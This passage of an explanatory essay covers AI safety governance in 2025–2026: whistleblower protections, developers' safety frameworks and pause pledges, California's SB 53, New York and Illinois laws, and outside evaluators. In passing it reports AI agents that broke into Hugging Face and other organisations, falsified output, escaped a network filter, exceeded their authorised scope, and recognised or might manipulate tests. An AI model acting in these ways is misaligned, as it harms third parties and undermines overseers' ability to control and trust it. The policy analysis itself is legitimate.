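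California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, goes further, but according to Sayidali and colleagues it protects employees only when they warn about catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that threshold, so to be protected, an employee who had warned about it would have had to argue that it could have been far worse.

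Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief, and would not have to show that anyone had broken the law. In late September 2026 Grassley asked for the Senate's unanimous consent to speed up the bill, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

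The bill would remove much of the legal uncertainty, but an employee could still struggle to prove why her employer fired her. When OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she opposed a risky product launch, it accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. A whistleblower law would let a court examine such a dispute, but probably only after the employee lost her job. Unlike the federal scheme for reporting securities fraud, the bill offers no financial reward, so a well-paid engineer would still risk a great deal.

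Protecting whistleblowers also does less good if the authority they warn has little power to act. The Volkswagen employee who spoke up in 2015 spoke to regulators who could keep the company's next models off the market. In the United States in 2026, a developer needed no agency's approval to test or release a new AI model.

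## Developers' own safety promises and the laws that lean on them

In the United States, the developer usually decides whether to hold back a dangerous model. Since 2023, the leading companies have published policies, known as safety frameworks, that describe when they would hold a model back. Several states have now passed laws based on these policies.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of conditional promises. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one of the first, and Anthropic (2026) describes its commitments as "if-then". If a model passes a certain level of capability, the company must introduce stricter safeguards. Each promise has four parts, which a framework might fill in as follows for biological weapons:

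1. A capability threshold: the model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
2. A test: experts question the model, or compare what people can do with and without its help.
3. A required safeguard: classifiers, which are separate programs, screen questions and answers and block dangerous ones. The company also protects the model's weights against theft.
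4. A promised response: the company delays release, or stops training, until the safeguards work.

This arrangement has advantages over legislation. The developer knows more about its model than any regulator, can stop it at any time, and can rewrite a threshold in weeks. It also commits itself before it knows what its next model can do, which is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma. The obvious weakness is that the developer writes the promise, runs the test and decides whether it has kept its word.

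### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) set out a policy that sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic added that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own to do so.

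The policy did change Anthropic's behaviour. The company developed better classifiers to comply with it, and in May 2025 activated its third level of safeguards for the relevant models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

Anthropic also reported small lapses in its record of changes to the policy. By October 2024, it had completed one round of tests three days late and run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, its tests were not designed to show that a model was still a safe distance from the threshold. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The month it activated the third level, it also narrowed that level's security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Each change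 may have been reasonable, but Anthropic could make it without outside approval.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before 3.0, still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter measures are now in the second group, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot commit to following them alone.

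Its main reason is competition. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Some safeguards it might need at higher levels also seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the strongest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

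In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, Holden Karnofsky expects some people to be upset. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically allowed for the case where competitors made no similar commitments. He is right, but this also supports the critics, because it means the pledge was never as firm as it sounded. A commitment to pause matters most when pausing is hard, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment before it faced that situation. Chris Painter of METR had a different worry, which he raised in Time, that without fixed thresholds danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

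Anthropic did retain some conditional promises. If it has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided it has strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must get outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need. Later revisions, up to version 3.4 by July 2026, clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

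### The cost of pausing alone

The competitive problem is easiest to see with two equally advanced companies, each deciding whether to pause until its safeguards are ready. The invented numbers in each cell show how good the outcome is for company A, then for company B.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. Both continue and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had paused.

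A penalty can change this. If a company lost 2 points for continuing without safeguards, A would get 2 or −1 by continuing and 3 or 0 by pausing, so both companies would pause. A promise to pause if the other company does can also work, but only if each can check on the other. Anthropic's remaining promises are of this kind, and it admits it will often lack the information to know whether they apply.

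The table shows why a company might not pause alone, but not that continuing would be right. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. That might be true if Anthropic is much more careful than its competitors, but any developer can believe this about itself, even though it cannot be true of them all.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers nevertheless stopped work several times in 2026, although no law required it.

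| Decision | What prompted it | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August, and holds back its largest planned run until 28 August | Mainly the intrusion into Hugging Face | After |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks and halts external hacking tests, as it announced on 31 August | Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests | After |
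| OpenAI pauses other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models in late September | An agent in training had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot | After an escape, but apparently before serious damage from it |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Before |

The dates of the August pauses come from Axios and the companies' own posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, traced it to the escape on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. If the Associated Press is right, the pause came even longer after the behaviour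 that prompted it. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Only the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on 28 September, followed the order set out in a safety framework: the company ran a test, found a problem and withheld the model. The other pauses were responses to incidents and probably prevented further harm, but to protect Hugging Face they would have had to come in May, when OpenAI first saw an agent reach the internet.

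A developer could also cross a threshold without pausing. On 1 September OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework. It limited the most powerful hacking functions to a small group and began releasing the model two days later. This is consistent with such frameworks, which promise adequate safeguards rather than a halt, but OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were adequate.

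The pauses also suggest that the table exaggerates how much a developer loses by stopping briefly. Six months after giving up its pledge to pause, Anthropic paused anyway, and OpenAI still released its flagship model within days of restarting its largest run. However, both companies had suffered embarrassing incidents and slowed down at about the same time, so neither really paused alone. Pausing for a year while a competitor carried on would be a much harder test.

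### California's SB 53

California's first attempt to require such precautions failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and called for an approach based on evidence of how AI was developing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A working group he convened then recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, and Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) describes how he reworked his next bill, SB 53, to follow that advice. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

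SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that they must report major changes within 30 days and send the state a confidential summary of catastrophic risks every three months. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report on its abilities, its limits and the results of their risk assessments.

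New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The table compares both laws with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
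| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

If a model had taken $500 million of computing to train, a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost its developer $50 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, about a millionth of the $965 billion investors valued Anthropic at in 2026. That is far less than 2 points in the payoff table. These companies probably care less about the penalty than about the publicity of a lawsuit, which only the state's attorney general can bring.

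SB 53's main requirement is that companies keep the promises they publish. As Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out, the law provides no systematic way to check whether they do. The attorney general must rely largely on whistleblowers, news reports and his own suspicions.

The law may also discourage clear promises. A company that commits to a specific test can break the law by skipping it, but one that promises "appropriate" testing is much harder to catch. The first public dispute was over what a company's promise meant. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that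 could also work alone for long periods.

Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises separate from their legal duties. Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework, so it could rewrite its better-known policy in February without anyone's permission.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists a loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls. The intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody. Some of the agents falsified their output, so the provision on deception might apply, but the statute also requires the deception to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition is a poor basis for a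 duty to report because a company could reasonably argue either way.

California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 in its first 11 months. The attorney general's suit over the intrusion relies on much older law.

The best defence of SB 53 is that it was meant to produce evidence for later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, agrees that California should not stop at SB 53, and recommends that the state strengthen independent testing and make sure it hears about serious incidents. Newsom himself said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". The defence is persuasive as long as the later laws are passed.

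### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York nearly enacted a much stronger law. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature approved in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December only with amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who had to begin registering in November 2026. The Act's main duties begin in January, so nobody can have broken them yet.

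Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which also requires safety frameworks and incident reports but adds outside audits, the most important provision that California dropped. With audits, the state does not have to rely on a company's own account of whether it has followed its framework. The law is too new for anyone to know how good the audits will be. Wiener predicted that audits could return in California under its next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

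In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI. On 29 September 2026 he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

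The accord and the Illinois law both call for outside scrutiny, but only companies covered by the law are legally required to accept it. A company that ignored the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", would face no penalty and would not have to publish its reasons.

Not all AI developers favour self-policing. Anthropic supported all three state laws, but in an essay in June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that transparency was no longer enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants compulsory testing by qualified outsiders for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a dangerous model. Such a rule would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful because it would also apply to competitors.

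### Why audits are difficult

AI evaluators mostly lack the agreed standards and legal right of access that financial auditors can rely on. They depend on the developer for access to the model, the computing power to test it and often an explanation of what they are seeing. A contract seen by Reuters bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and what a company regards as a trade secret may be what outsiders need to judge the risk.

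Expertise is also scarce, and governments compete for it with the companies they oversee, sometimes successfully. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports.

Even with full access, evaluators can't be sure what their results mean. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that people had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that each step from a model to a group of interacting agents adds sources of variation.

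Another problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not quite as well as people could. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had declined to give a formal assessment. The model remarked so often on seeming to be in a test that Apollo doubted it could learn much without many more experiments.

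A language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test. Good results are weaker evidence of safety when a model can recognise the test, although this doesn't prove that it behaves worse elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that future models may be able to manipulate tests as well as detect them, and says that a developer would then have to treat much of its own evidence as suspect.

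### Evaluators inside the companies

One response is to watch what models do during training and everyday work instead of relying on tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He also called for companies to coordinate the pace of development and for governments to cooperate, but Anthropic could begin embedding evaluators without waiting for others. It promised them access similar to an employee's, so they could observe training and talk to staff. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

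Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it would remove confidential information but did not want to approve whole reports.

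Payment is another difficulty. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) notes that the two companies already run a joint business group, although other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own policy requires reviewers of its Risk Reports to have no conflicts of interest, and Accenture would be an awkward choice under the same rule. Nonprofit evaluators avoid some of these conflicts, but someone still has to pay them, a problem the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian raised in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

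OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training rewards models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors missed.
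- Transluce will spend about six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much detail is needed to protect its independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any omissions affect its conclusions. It can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

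These are useful investigations by credible organisations, and no law forced OpenAI to allow them. But they fall well short of what Altman promised. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the projects are short, that evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and that OpenAI limits who they may talk to. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide what it wanted.

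None of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Zvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. California's attorney general would also need to know this to enforce SB 53.
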